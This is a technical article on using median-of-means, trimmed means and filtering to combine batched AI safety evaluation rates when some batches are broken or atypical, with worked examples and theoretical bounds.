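# Median-of-means and trimmed aggregation of batched AI safety evaluations

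## Safety rates measured in batches, and how to combine them

The median-of-means and the trimmed mean are two ways of estimating an average that keep a few extreme values from dominating the result. To compute a median-of-means, one splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the middle average. To compute a trimmed mean, one drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Statisticians have studied both for decades. Both may also suit AI safety testing, where evaluators often need to combine many separate measurements of how frequently a model does something unsafe into one rate, and suspect that some of the measurements are wrong.

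A safety evaluation often summarizes thousands of small tests in a single number, such as the share of harmful requests that a language model complies with. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a *trial* as one attempt at a test item, a *transcript* as the complete record of that trial (the model's outputs, its reasoning, any tools it used), and a *grader* as the logic that scores it. A grader can be a few lines of code that look for a string, a second language model working from a written rubric, or a person. Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often a model will write a phishing email on request. Each trial is one request and one reply, and the grader uses the transcript to decide whether the model complied. The rate is the number of trials in which the model complied divided by the total number of trials.

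One trial per request is rarely enough, since a model may answer the same request differently each time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run several trials per item in its *Best Practice* (2026). It adds that answers vary even at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's word choice, because of how the provider's servers process requests. The guidance covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but refusal tests use the same trials, graders and logs.

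As the number of trials grows, evaluators split the work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s *Running Evals* lists "sharding" as a feature of its evaluation software, Inspect. Sharding divides one task's samples among several workers and merges their logs afterwards. A group of trials run together under the same conditions is a *batch* (or shard). Evaluators may split trials purely for convenience, sending the same mix of requests to twenty machines, or deliberately by condition, with one batch per language, phrasing of the request or grader. Even a split made for convenience can affect the results, because different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

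An evaluation runs K batches of m trials each, for a total of n = Km trials. In the simplest case, all batches share a *common rate* p, the probability of the unsafe event in any trial. Batch results then differ only by chance, though in practice they can also differ for more serious reasons.

### Luck, breakage and real differences

The first source of variation between batches is chance. If p is 4% and a batch has 500 trials, the expected count is 20 unsafe replies, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. A sound batch can therefore easily have 12 or 28 unsafe replies, a rate of 2.4% or 5.6%. This variation shrinks as trials accumulate, and a plain average handles it well.

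Suppose someone gives the grader in one batch the wrong instructions, and it flags every reply, including polite refusals. That batch has a flag rate of 100% no matter which model is tested. This is a *contaminated batch*, meaning its recorded results need not reflect the model's behaviour at all. (Evaluators also use "contamination" for the leakage of test questions into training data, which is a different problem.) ε is the fraction of batches that are contaminated.

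Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, Inspect does not treat a trial that runs out of time as an error. It stops the trial early and still scores it, nearly always as "incorrect". This is harsh but sensible in a capability test. But if the test is whether an agent will carry out a harmful task, and "correct" means that the agent completed it, then "incorrect" counts as safe behaviour. One overloaded machine can then produce a whole batch with a perfect safety score. Crashes can have the same effect under an optional setting, described in UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, that scores trials that ended in an error, using whatever state they had reached, and includes them in the metrics.

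Faults like these affect many trials at once. Anthropic gives the example of several trials that fail because the machine has too little memory. Because these failures share a cause, the trials are not independent, and the results become unreliable as a measure of the agent. This is the main reason to treat the batch, rather than the single trial, as the unit that may be good or bad. Nothing in a single yes-or-no record shows that it is wrong, but a batch with five hundred yeses in a row suggests a fault when the other batches have about twenty each.

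The hardest case is an *atypical batch*, a sound batch whose true rate differs from that of most others. Suppose one batch presents the same requests in a language that the model's safety training barely covered, and the model complies 40% of the time. The grader is right, the logs are in order, and 40% is the batch's true rate. Variation in true rates among sound batches is called *heterogeneity*, and η measures its size as the largest distance between any sound batch's rate and the common rate. In this example, η is 36 percentage points.

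Batch means alone can't show whether a mean of 40% comes from a bad grader or a real weakness, so someone has to read the transcripts. The International Network tells evaluators to keep full logs for this sort of reason, since bugs and misconfigurations can alter results without showing up in the aggregate statistics. To use any of the methods below, an evaluator also needs the logs to know which trial belonged to which batch.

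### Twenty batches, two of them bad

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 batches of 500 trials. In 18 of them, everything works and the true rate is 4%. In another, every trial hits the time limit and is counted as safe, so the batch records 0%. In the last, a little before the halfway mark, the grader starts flagging every trial, and the batch records 60%. Two of the 20 batches are faulty, so ε is 10%, and η is zero because the sound batches all have the same true rate.

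The *pooled mean* is all recorded events divided by all trials. The sound batches contribute about 18 × 20 = 360 events, the timed-out batch none, and the batch with the faulty grader 300. The total is about 660 events in 10,000 trials, or 6.6%, when the true rate is 4%. The 60% batch raises the mean by 2.8 points and the 0% batch lowers it by only 0.2, because a faulty batch can be up to 96 points above the true rate but at most 4 points below it. The usual 95% confidence interval, computed as if all 10,000 trials were independent and sound, runs from about 6.1% to 7.1% and so excludes the true rate. If the evaluator ran ten times as many trials with the same proportion of faults, the interval would narrow around 6.6%.

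The *median of batch means* is the middle value when the 20 batch rates are sorted (with an even number, usually the average of the two middle values, here the tenth and eleventh). The 0% and 60% rates are at opposite ends of the list, so the middle falls among the sound batches and the median is close to 4%, with a random error of roughly a quarter of a percentage point. The median would be exactly the same if the faulty grader had produced 100% instead of 60%.

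The *trimmed mean* is the average of the batch means after removing a fixed share of the highest and lowest. Here, a 10% trimmed mean removes two batches from each end. This excludes both bad batches and two good ones, and the remaining 16 average close to 4%. According to *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017), which traces the method to work by Tukey in the 1940s, such techniques often produce significant bias. The risk is greatest with lopsided data, such as counts of rare events, because equal cuts at the two ends do not balance.

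*Median-of-means* generalizes the median of batch means. In *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) define it as the median of the block means when the data are partitioned into blocks of roughly equal size. A *block* may be one batch, several merged batches, or a random group of trials. When each block is one batch, median-of-means equals the median of batch means.

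When observations are independent draws from a single distribution, the theory holds however they are assigned to blocks. In batched evaluations, the blocks have to follow batch boundaries if the median is to protect against bad batches. Suppose the evaluator in the example shuffles all 10,000 trials and deals them into 20 random blocks of 500. Each block then gets about 25 trials from the batch with the faulty grader and about 25 from the timed-out batch, so every block mean is close to 6.6%, and so is their median. Merging whole batches into larger blocks is less drastic but has a similar drawback. The larger blocks have steadier means, but one contaminated batch spoils the sound batches that share its block.

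The standard measure of how much contamination a method can tolerate is its *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of contaminated inputs that can push an estimate arbitrarily far, or to the end of its range. For quantities without an upper limit, one extreme value can move a plain mean arbitrarily far, a 10% trimmed mean holds until more than 10% of the inputs are extreme in the same direction, and the median holds until about half are.

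The breakdown point is a slightly misleading guide for rates, because a rate cannot exceed 100%. A single contaminated batch out of 20 can move the pooled mean by at most 5 points, so it cannot push the mean to the end of the range, but 5 points is more than the whole of a 4% rate. Similarly, if three batches in the example had recorded 100%, one of them would remain after trimming and raise the trimmed mean by about 6 points, to 10%. That estimate would be useless even though it is far from 100%. For low rates, the relevant measure is how far a given amount of contamination can shift the estimate compared with p. Low rates are also close to the bottom of the range, and the median falls to 0% if more than half of the batches record 0%.

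### The rate one wants to know

The median and the trimmed mean look like clear improvements in the example because its two odd batches were broken. Suppose instead that all 20 batches are sound and that each covers a different language. In 19 languages the model complies 4% of the time, and in the last it complies 40% of the time.

| Summary | Two broken batches | One atypical language |
|---|---|---|
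| Pooled mean | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Median of batch means | about 4% | about 4% |
| 10% trimmed mean | about 4% | about 4% |
| Median-of-means, shuffled blocks | about 6.6% | about 5.8% |
| Highest batch | 60% | 40% |

The median is close to 4% in both columns, which is the model's true rate in the left-hand column but the rate in a typical language in the right-hand one. An evaluator who reported only the median for the right-hand column would omit the most important information in the data.

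An *estimand* is the quantity that an estimate is meant to estimate. In *New Report*, a February 2026 notice about its publication AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) complains that evaluators often report one accuracy figure without making clear whether it estimates the model's accuracy on a fixed set of test items or on the wider population of similar items. The two estimates may be nearly equal, but their uncertainties differ, and NIST wants evaluators to state which they mean.

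Batched safety rates raise the same kind of choice. The pooled mean correctly estimates the average rate over the 20 languages, 5.8%, and the median correctly estimates the rate in a typical language, 4%. The International Network recommends that evaluators choose the statistic to suit the purpose, using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. For risk, evaluators might therefore report the 40%. But the worst case is also the statistic that a single broken grader can most easily ruin, as the 60% in the other column shows. The average and typical rates coincide only when the sound batches share a rate, exactly or nearly, and only then is there a common rate to recover.

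### Where median-of-means comes from

Several groups developed median-of-means independently, mostly without bad data in mind. It is usually credited first to Nemirovsky and Yudin's 1983 book on optimisation. Levin's *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures* reconstructs their estimate for independent measurements that share a mean but may differ in distribution. The method divides the measurements into groups, takes a weighted mean of each group, and then takes a weighted median of those means. Levin adds that it was little used because nobody had explained it with an explicit, tight calculation. In 1986 Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani used a median to make randomised counting algorithms more reliable. The algorithm is run several times and the median of the answers is taken, and the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the certainty required, as Jerrum and Sinclair (1989) summarise in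 *Approximating the Permanent*. Alon, Matias and Szegedy (1996), in *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments*, took the median of several averages to estimate statistics of a long data stream with very little memory. Each average has at most a one-in-eight chance of being far off, and the median can be far off only if about half of the averages are. The name came later, after others had rediscovered the estimator, according to *Solving Stochastic Fixed-Point Equations with High Probability* (2026).

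In all of this early work, every group of observations was sound and the only problem was an unlucky draw. Safety batches can also differ because a grader is broken or because the model really does behave worse in one language. The question is whether a median or a trimmed mean can still recover p when a fraction ε of the batches is contaminated, the sound ones differ by up to η, and the event is so rare that many batches may record none. No published study appears to have applied median-of-means to batched safety rates. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI safety evaluation: theorems about idealised data, experiments with deliberately corrupted inputs, and sciences that have long had to combine conflicting measurements from different instruments and laboratories.

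## Theory for independent trials: what the median and trimming add to a plain average

The simplest theory assumes that all trials are independent, that each has the same probability of an unsafe result, and that none of the data is bad. A plain average does well in that case, so a median isn't needed. But a short argument shows that a median of block means also does well, and most of the later results on bad data adapt that argument.

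### A median of block means on clean data

The short proof in Lugosi and Mendelson's survey assumes that each trial has mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a yes-or-no outcome, coded 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, μ is the rate p and σ is √(p(1 − p)). The proof divides the n trials into K blocks of m trials each.

The mean of m independent trials has standard deviation σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, any quantity with finite variance lands more than t standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/t². For t = 2, this means each block mean has at most a one-in-four chance of being more than 2σ/√m from μ. We call such a block a miss.

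The median can be off by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half of the blocks miss. On average no more than a quarter of them do, so the number of misses would have to exceed its expected value by at least K/4. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a count of independent yes-or-no events can stray above its expectation, and here it puts the probability at no more than e^(−K/8). Therefore

|median-of-means − μ| ≤ 2σ/√m, with probability at least 1 − e^(−K/8).

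Larger blocks shrink the margin of error and more blocks raise the confidence, so an evaluator with a fixed number of trials has to trade one for the other.

If all 20 batches of 500 trials in the earlier example are sound and p is 4%, then σ is 0.196, 2σ/√m is 0.0175 and e^(−20/8) is 0.082. The median of the batch means is therefore within about 1.75 percentage points of the true rate with probability at least about 92%.

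The theorem's 8% bound is very cautious. Chebyshev's inequality allows each batch a 25% chance of missing, but a batch of 500 such trials misses by that much only about 5% of the time. Even at 25%, an exact binomial calculation puts the chance of ten or more misses among 20 batches at 1.4%. At 5%, that chance is below one in ten million. The bound is loose because the theorem covers every distribution with a finite variance.

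The main advantage of median-of-means is that its error bound grows slowly as the required confidence rises. For a failure probability of at most δ, one uses 8 log(1/δ) blocks, rounded up (all logarithms here are natural), and the error is then at most σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n). Statisticians call an estimator *sub-Gaussian* if its error grows only with √log(1/δ), as it does when one averages normally distributed data. If one knows only that the variance is finite, the best general guarantee for the plain mean is about σ/√(nδ), and some distributions nearly reach that bound. At a failure probability of one in a million, the bound is 1,000 times σ/√n for the plain mean and 21 times for median-of-means. At 5%, however, the plain mean has the better bound, 4.5 times σ/√n against 9.8. The bounds are equal at a failure probability of about 0.6%, so even for heavy-tailed data the guarantee favours median-of-means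 only at confidence levels above about 99.4%.

The number of blocks also depends on the confidence level one wants. With 20 blocks, this theorem guarantees at most 92% confidence, and 99.9% takes 56 blocks. Someone whose blocks are batches may not be able to choose how many there are. The survey also proves that some dependence on the confidence level is unavoidable, because no single estimator is sub-Gaussian over a wide range of confidence levels for all distributions with a finite variance.

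### Why the heavy-tail argument does not carry over to rates

Median-of-means became popular for handling heavy-tailed data, such as insurance claims, where one observation can outweigh thousands of others. A yes-or-no trial can't have that much influence, since one trial in 10,000 changes the rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point.

For bounded data like these, the plain mean already has a guarantee of the logarithmic kind. By Bernstein's inequality, a classical bound for averages of bounded variables, a measured rate is within

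σ√(2L/n) + L/(3n), where L = log(2/δ),

of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same 10,000 clean trials at the same 92% confidence, this comes to about 0.5 points, against 1.75 for the median. At a failure probability of one in a million, the plain mean's margin is 1.1 points. Median-of-means would need 111 blocks of 90 trials, and its margin would be 4.1 points, which is more than the rate itself.

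So on clean yes-or-no data, the median offers no protection that the plain average lacks, and it is less precise. According to Lugosi and Mendelson, with many large blocks the variance of median-of-means approaches (π/2)σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for the plain mean, provided the number of blocks does not grow too fast. The ratio π/2 is about 1.57, so in the example the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.25 points, and an evaluator would need 57% more trials to bring it back down. The added expense may be trivial for short prompts with an automatic grader, but it is serious if each trial is an agent working for hours or if a person reads every transcript.

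Minsker and Ndaoud (2020), in *Robust and efficient mean estimation*, propose avoiding the loss by averaging the block means, with less weight on blocks whose observations are widely spread. Their estimator has the same large-sample variance as the plain mean, and it needs only some fixed share of the blocks to be clean, whereas the median needs half. In simulations, they drew 2,500 observations from a skewed distribution and replaced up to 150 of them with the value 1,000. Their estimator beat median-of-means, and its advantage grew with the number of outliers.

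Weighting blocks by the inverse of their standard deviation would be a poor choice for safety rates, because it relies on bad values to inflate the spread of their block. A batch in which the grader flags every reply has no spread, so it would receive unlimited weight, as would a batch in which every trial timed out and counted as safe. Even among sound batches, one with 12 unsafe replies in 500 would get 1.5 times the weight of one with 28, which pulls the estimate down.

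### When one bad batch matters

The reason to accept the drawbacks of a median, then, is to protect against bad data. The damage bad data can do to a pooled rate depends heavily on the rate itself.

If one of K equal batches records a rate of q when the true rate is p, the pooled rate moves by (q − p)/K. Since q lies between 0 and 1, the shift is never more than 1/K, or 5 percentage points with 20 batches. If the true rate is 40%, the pooled rate falls between 38% and 43%, a difference that would change few decisions. If the true rate is 0.1%, the pooled rate falls between 0.095% and 5.1%, and the upper figure is about fifty times the true rate.

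Adding batches reduces the effect of a single all-unsafe batch only slowly. The evaluator would need about 10,000 batches to keep one from raising a rate of 0.1% above 0.11%. The bound on batch rates gives real protection when p is well above 1/K, but almost none when p is well below it.

### What trimming guarantees

The trimmed mean ranges from the plain mean, when no inputs are removed, to the median, when as many as possible are removed from each end.

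The trimmed mean is old, but its guarantees for finite samples are recent. In *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) prove that it is sub-Gaussian for every distribution with a finite variance if one removes about log(4/δ) inputs from each end. They first fix the two values at which the cuts fall. The inputs between those values then behave like independent draws from a distribution confined to that interval, so Bernstein's inequality applies to them, much as it does to rates. They then show that the cuts have not moved the mean very far. Under slightly stronger assumptions, light trimming loses almost no efficiency, and the confidence intervals are about as short as the usual normal ones.

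Theorists usually model bad data as the work of an adversary, who inspects the sound data and then changes up to a fraction α of the inputs. (ε stays reserved for the fraction of contaminated batches.) An accident is rarely so well aimed, so a guarantee against the adversary covers accidents as well. Against this adversary, Oliveira and colleagues remove αn inputs from each end, plus the log(4/δ) from before. Removing fewer than αn is dangerous, because every bad value may lie at the same end and whatever survives the cut can be arbitrarily large. If one removes at least αn, each surviving value in the sorted list is at most αn places away from where it would stand in the clean list. The contaminated trimmed mean is therefore trapped between two lopsided trimmed means of the clean data. Its error is at most a constant times

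σ(√α + √(log(4/δ)/n)),

and over all distributions with a finite variance no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, reach the same order with a variant. They use half of the data to choose an upper and a lower cut-off, then average the other half after moving any value beyond a cut-off to that cut-off. An upper bound on α is enough to apply the method, but a looser bound gives a weaker guarantee.

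The constants in such a theorem can be large. Suppose the adversary has altered 1% of 10,000 trials, the true rate is 4% and the evaluator wants 95% confidence. The explicit version of Lugosi and Mendelson's bound then guarantees only that the estimate is within 59 percentage points of the truth. Results like this show how the error scales with α, but they don't give an evaluator a usable margin of error.

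For rates, trimming makes sense only when the inputs are batch means, not individual yes-or-no trials. The sorted trials here are 9,600 zeros followed by 400 ones. To prepare for 1% contamination at 95% confidence, the rule removes 105 trials from each end. If the data were in fact clean, this would lower the estimate from 4% to 295/9,790, or 3.0%. Trimming 4% or more from each end would remove every unsafe reply and give an estimate of zero.

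However, there are few batch means. With 20 of them, of which two may be bad, the rule removes seven from each end and leaves six. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because at this confidence and 10% contamination its conditions require more than 40 inputs. The trimmed mean may still work well with 20 batches, as it did in the example that removed two from each end, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

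### When bad trials are scattered

Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020) showed in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* that median-of-means can handle any share α of outliers, such as altered trials, below one half, as long as there are more than twice as many blocks as outliers. The constant in their bound grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2α)^1.5, so at α = 40% it is about eleven times as large as with no outliers. Their model assumes that the sound observations are still an independent sample, which excludes cases where someone chose which ones to remove.

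de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, allow for the full adversary. Their condition is similar: 2αn < K, so there must be more than twice as many blocks as altered trials. One altered trial can spoil at most one block, so αn of them spoil at most αn blocks. Sort the block means as they would have been without interference. The clean median is in the middle of this list, at position K/2. Changing αn entries can push the reported median no further than the clean values at positions K/2 − αn and K/2 + αn. If K is more than twice αn, both positions exist, and the median stays within the range of the clean block means. How far it can move then depends on how spread out those means are near their middle.

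The argument's condition is demanding. With 20 blocks, it covers at most nine altered trials out of 10,000. Covering 1%, or 100 trials, requires more than 200 blocks, and at 95% confidence the paper's recipe for distributions with a finite variance requires at least 369, with 27 trials in each. With 369 blocks, the reported median can lie anywhere between the 85th and the 285th of the clean block means. If the true rate is 4%, the 85th block typically has no unsafe replies and the 285th has two, so the argument allows an answer anywhere from 0% to 7.4%. The same 100 altered trials can move the pooled mean by at most one percentage point, to 3% or 5%.

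Under adversarial contamination, the error falls as n grows but then levels off, so more trials would not eliminate it. At α = 1% and 95% confidence, it starts to level off at around 370 trials. De Juan and Mazuelas collect the known results on the remaining error for different kinds of data. The entries below omit constant factors and are in units of σ, with the value at α = 1% in brackets.

| Distribution of the observations | Best possible | Median-of-means | Trimmed mean |
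|---|---|---|---|
| Any with finite variance | √α (0.10) | √α (0.10) | √α (0.10) |
| Light tails (sub-Gaussian) | α√log(1/α) (0.021) | α^(2/3) (0.046) | α√log(1/α) (0.021) |
| Normal | α (0.010) | α (0.010) | α√log(1/α) (0.021) |

If one can assume only finite variance, no estimator beats median-of-means by more than a constant factor. With light tails, trimming does better, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean and block means inherit some of the lopsidedness. In units of σ, the resulting bias is of order 1/m for blocks of m trials. Larger blocks reduce this bias, but they also leave fewer blocks, and the error from altered trials grows as α√m. The two errors balance when m is about α^(−2/3), or 22 trials at α = 1%, and both are then of order α^(2/3). De Juan and Mazuelas prove that no choice of block number improves on this rate for sub-exponential distributions,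 which have slightly heavier tails than sub-Gaussian ones. In their simulations with ten million draws from the positive half of a normal distribution, which is sub-Gaussian but lopsided, the error also shrank no faster than α^(2/3) for any block size they tried.

The ranking reverses for symmetric data. Median-of-means attains the best possible order, α, for normal data and for a class of symmetric distributions that includes some with heavy tails. Trimming falls slightly short of that order for normal data.

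The paper also compares the largest share of contamination that existing proofs cover, which is 40% for median-of-means and 13% for the trimmed mean. These limits depend on the proof. The 13% applies to the split-sample variant, while the theorem of Oliveira and colleagues covers any share below one half, given enough data.

Where a safety rate belongs in this table depends on how rare the event is. "Light tails" here means light relative to σ, and σ is small when events are rare. One measure of tail weight is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, in units of σ, which is 3 for a normal distribution. For yes-or-no outcomes it is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is 1.2 at a rate of 40%, 23 at 4% and nearly 1,000 at 0.1%. A 40% rate therefore fits the light-tailed row, while a 0.1% rate behaves much more like the worst cases in the finite-variance row. The example that Lugosi and Mendelson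 use to show that √α is unavoidable is itself a rare event, a variable that is zero except with probability α, and an adversary who can change a fraction α of the data can erase the nonzero values.

The limit is easier to see with yes-or-no records. Suppose 5% of the recorded replies are unsafe, and up to 1% of the records may be wrong. The true rate could be 4%, with some safe replies marked unsafe, or 6%, with some unsafe replies marked safe. The records would look the same in both cases, so any estimate is at least one percentage point away from one of the two rates. Apart from chance, the pooled mean is never more than one point away from either.

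So if bad trials may be anywhere, medians and trimming cannot improve on the plain average in the worst case. To do better, an evaluator needs information beyond the yes-or-no results, such as which trials ran together. Suppose 10,000 trials run in 20 equal batches and the grader fails for one whole batch, spoiling 500 trials. If the evaluator treats these as scattered faults, the median of means needs more than 1,000 blocks of fewer than ten trials each, and most of those blocks would contain no unsafe reply. Making each batch a block limits the damage to one of 20 block means.

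## Theory for corrupted and differing batches

In the running example, shuffling would scatter the 1,000 bad trials from two batches. The guarantee for scattered faults would then require over 2,000 blocks of fewer than five trials each, and the median of their means would be zero. With whole batches as blocks, the same trials spoil only two of the 20 block means.

Merging batches weakens this protection. When each block holds g batches, every bad batch may spoil a different block, so the median is safe only while ε is below 1/(2g). With five batches per block, the 20 batches form four blocks, and two bad batches can spoil half of them. Splitting batches does less harm. The share of bad blocks stays at 10%, but the means of the sound blocks vary more, so the bad blocks can move the median further. One batch per block is the natural choice unless the evaluator knows more about how the faults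 arose.

In *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026) explain the benefit of batches by how much an adversary has to change. An adversary who can alter single trials turns a 4% rate into a 5% rate by changing 1% of them. An adversary who has to replace whole batches of 500 trials must replace about 41% of the batches to turn a distribution of counts centred on 20 into one centred on 25. This share is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. If two distributions are γ apart for single trials, they are at least of order γ√m apart for batches of m trials, up to the maximum of 1.

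Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) point out in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that if each batch has only one trial, this advantage disappears and the limit for scattered faults applies again.

### A limit on every method

The standard model of this problem comes from Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. Their motivating example is learning which words usually follow a given word from what millions of people type on their phones. Each person types too little to reveal this alone, so their data must be combined, but people type differently and a few may be trying to sabotage the result. The model assumes that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the batches are sound, meaning that their trials are independent and follow a distribution within η of the target. The other batches may contain anything, and an adversary may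 fill them after seeing the sound ones. A safety rate is the simplest case, with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary.

Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can guarantee an error below 2η + ε/√(2m), even with infinitely many batches. They add up the errors over all outcomes. With two outcomes this counts every error twice, since overstating the unsafe share by one point understates the safe share by one point. For a rate, the limit is therefore

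η + ε/(2√(2m)),

which is also how Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, state it. With ε = 10%, m = 500 and η = 1 percentage point, it comes to about 1.16 points. The contaminated batches account for only 0.16 of that, and heterogeneity accounts for the rest.

The proof uses two worlds with different true rates but identical data. With the numbers above, the sound batches have a rate of 49.84% in the first world and 50.16% in the second. A batch of 500 has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points at either rate, so the two distributions of batch results almost coincide, with a total variation distance of at most ε.

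The adversary uses the contaminated batches to hide the small difference that remains, by making both worlds produce the same distribution of batch results. In this distribution, the probability of each result is proportional to the larger of its probabilities in the two original worlds. The contaminated batches have slightly more unsafe replies in the first world and slightly fewer in the second. Contaminating 10% of the batches is enough in either world because the original distributions were so close.

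The last step uses heterogeneity to set the common rate at 48.84% in the first world, one point below the sound batches, and at 51.16% in the second, one point above them. Both choices stay within η, and neither changes the data. The two common rates are now 2.32 points apart, so any estimate misses at least one of them by at least 1.16 points. Since the data are the same in both worlds, no method can come closer than 1.16 points with probability above one half in both.

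The η term depends on how the common rate p is defined. In the construction, the rates of all the sound batches differ from p in the same direction. That can happen if p is the rate among real users and all the test prompts are slightly too easy, but not if p is the average rate over the sound batches, because their rates cannot all be above or all be below their own average.

The construction also uses rates near one half, where batch results vary most. At a 4% rate, the standard deviation of a batch mean is 0.88 points instead of 2.2, which makes two nearby rates easier to tell apart. The 0.16 limit therefore does not apply to the running example, which needs its own calculation at the lower rate.

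### How far bad batches can shift the median

Suppose the sound batches share a rate of 4% and the contaminated 10% of batches all have much higher measured rates. The median of all the batches is then the 55.6th percentile of the sound ones rather than the 50th, since 0.5/0.9 is 0.556. On a normal curve, that is 0.14 standard deviations above the centre, or about 0.12 percentage points here. In the running example, one bad batch is high and the other is low, so the two shifts cancel.

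The shift grows slowly at first. The figures below are for 20 batches of 500 trials, with a true rate of 4% and bad batches that all record 100%.

| Bad batches out of 20 | Shift in the median | Shift in the pooled mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 points | 9.6 points |
| 4 | 0.28 points | 19.2 points |
| 6 | 0.5 points | 28.8 points |
| 8 | 0.8 points | 38.4 points |
| 9 | 1.2 points | 43.2 points |

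If ten batches are bad, the median fails because one of its two middle values is bad. Two bad batches shift the median by about half its ordinary random error, which is 0.25 points.

For small ε the shift is roughly 1.25εσ/√m, so it depends on ε and m in the same way as Qiao and Valiant's limit. Repeating their two-world argument at a 4% rate, with batch means treated as normally distributed, shows that the sound rates in the two worlds can be about 0.24 points apart. Any estimate can therefore be wrong by half of that, or 0.12 points, which is exactly the most that the bad batches can shift the median. When there are many large batches with a shared rate, no method has a better worst case than the median.

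The normal approximation is smooth, but the rate in a batch of 500 moves in steps of 0.2 points. These steps are larger than the shift itself, so 0.12 is an average over many possible runs. The steps matter more as unsafe replies become rarer.

If the sound batches' rates differ from p by up to η, the worst case for the median is that they all equal p + η. With η at one point, the total shift in the example is about 1.1 points. The median thus comes close to the theoretical limit, and it doesn't require ε or η as inputs.

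Qiao and Valiant's own algorithm achieves the same order of error with a more complicated procedure. For a yes-or-no outcome, it counts how many batches recorded each possible number of unsafe replies. It then finds a narrow range of rates that could explain nearly all of these counts and returns the middle of that range. It guarantees an error of at most 3η + 60ε/√m, but requires ε below 1/900 and on the order of m/ε² batches, which is more than 400 million when m = 500. The algorithm is useful for distributions over many words, where taking a median for each word is not good enough, but it has no clear advantage over the median for estimating a single safety rate.

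### Filtering out bad batches

A median uses only the order of the batch means, which costs some precision when most batches are sound. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, use the median as a reference point instead. Their algorithm identifies batches far from it, deletes some of them and pools the rest. Much of the paper is about finding which of many possible word groupings reveals the corruption. With only two outcomes there is nothing to search for, and the procedure is short:

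1. Take the median of the batch means.
2. Give each batch a corruption score. The score is zero within a cut-off distance of the median, and the squared distance from the median beyond it.
3. Compare the observed variance of the batch means with the binomial variance, r(1 − r)/m, where r is the pooled rate of the batches still in use. If the two are close, stop and return r.
4. Otherwise, delete batches at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until the total score is low enough. Then return to step 3.

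The variance comparison works because a bad batch at distance D from the rest adds to the observed variance in proportion to D², but changes the pooled rate, and so the binomial variance, only in proportion to D. In the running example, the variance of the batch means is more than 100 times what a common rate of 6.6% would produce. The ratio drops to about two when the 60% batch is removed, and to about one when the 0% batch is removed as well.

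Random deletion makes the proof simple. With enough batches, the total score of the sound ones is very likely to stay below a known bound. The algorithm deletes only while the total score of all batches is at least 20 times that bound. The sound batches therefore account for at most a twentieth of the total, and each deletion removes a bad batch with probability at least 95%.

Jain and Orlitsky prove that the error is at most of order ε√(log(1/ε)/m) for any ε up to 40%, given enough batches. This exceeds the theoretical limit by a factor of √log(1/ε), because bad batches can fall just inside the cut-off. If the cut-off were three standard deviations, or 2.6 points in the example, two bad batches at that distance would not be deleted and would raise the pooled rate by 0.26 points, whereas they could raise the median by at most 0.12 points.

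The constants in the proof are far too large for an evaluation of this size. With ε = 10% and 500 trials per batch, the cut-off is about 30 points. The 0% batch is only four points from the median, so it scores zero. The 60% batch gets a positive score, but the variance tolerance is so large that the algorithm stops before deleting anything and returns the contaminated estimate of 6.6%. This is consistent with the theorem, which only guarantees an error within about 50 points here. Jain and Orlitsky chose the parameters for their simulations by trial runs, and the results were much better than these bounds suggest.

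With the three-standard-deviation cut-off and a correspondingly strict variance test, the filter would probably delete both bad batches in the example and pool the other 18. The standard error would then be about 0.21 points, compared with about 0.26 for the median. To get this extra precision, an evaluator has to choose an ε, a cut-off and a tolerance, none of which the median needs. The filter would also delete a sound batch in an unusual language as readily as a broken one.

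### Sound batches that differ a little

When sound batches have slightly different rates, their means vary more than the binomial formula predicts, and a strict filter starts to delete good data. Jain and Orlitsky suggest loosening the filter's parameters, which adds a term of order η to the error. Kamath and colleagues work out the details for a different algorithm, one designed to hide any one person's data. They allow the variance to exceed its binomial value by terms of order η/m and η². If η is one percentage point, η² alone is 0.0001, which is larger than the binomial variance of 0.000077 for a batch of 500 at a 4% rate. Even modest heterogeneity can therefore more than double the variance an evaluator should expect. The error again grows by a term of order η, and the user has to supply η in advance.

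In Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, the sound batches may have different means, and the observations need only a bounded variance. For a single quantity, measured in units of σ, the error is of order

√(ε/m) + √(1/n) + η.

Longer batches reduce the first term, and more trials of any kind reduce the second, but neither reduces η. If every test prompt is slightly easier than real use, running the same test for another month will not correct the result.

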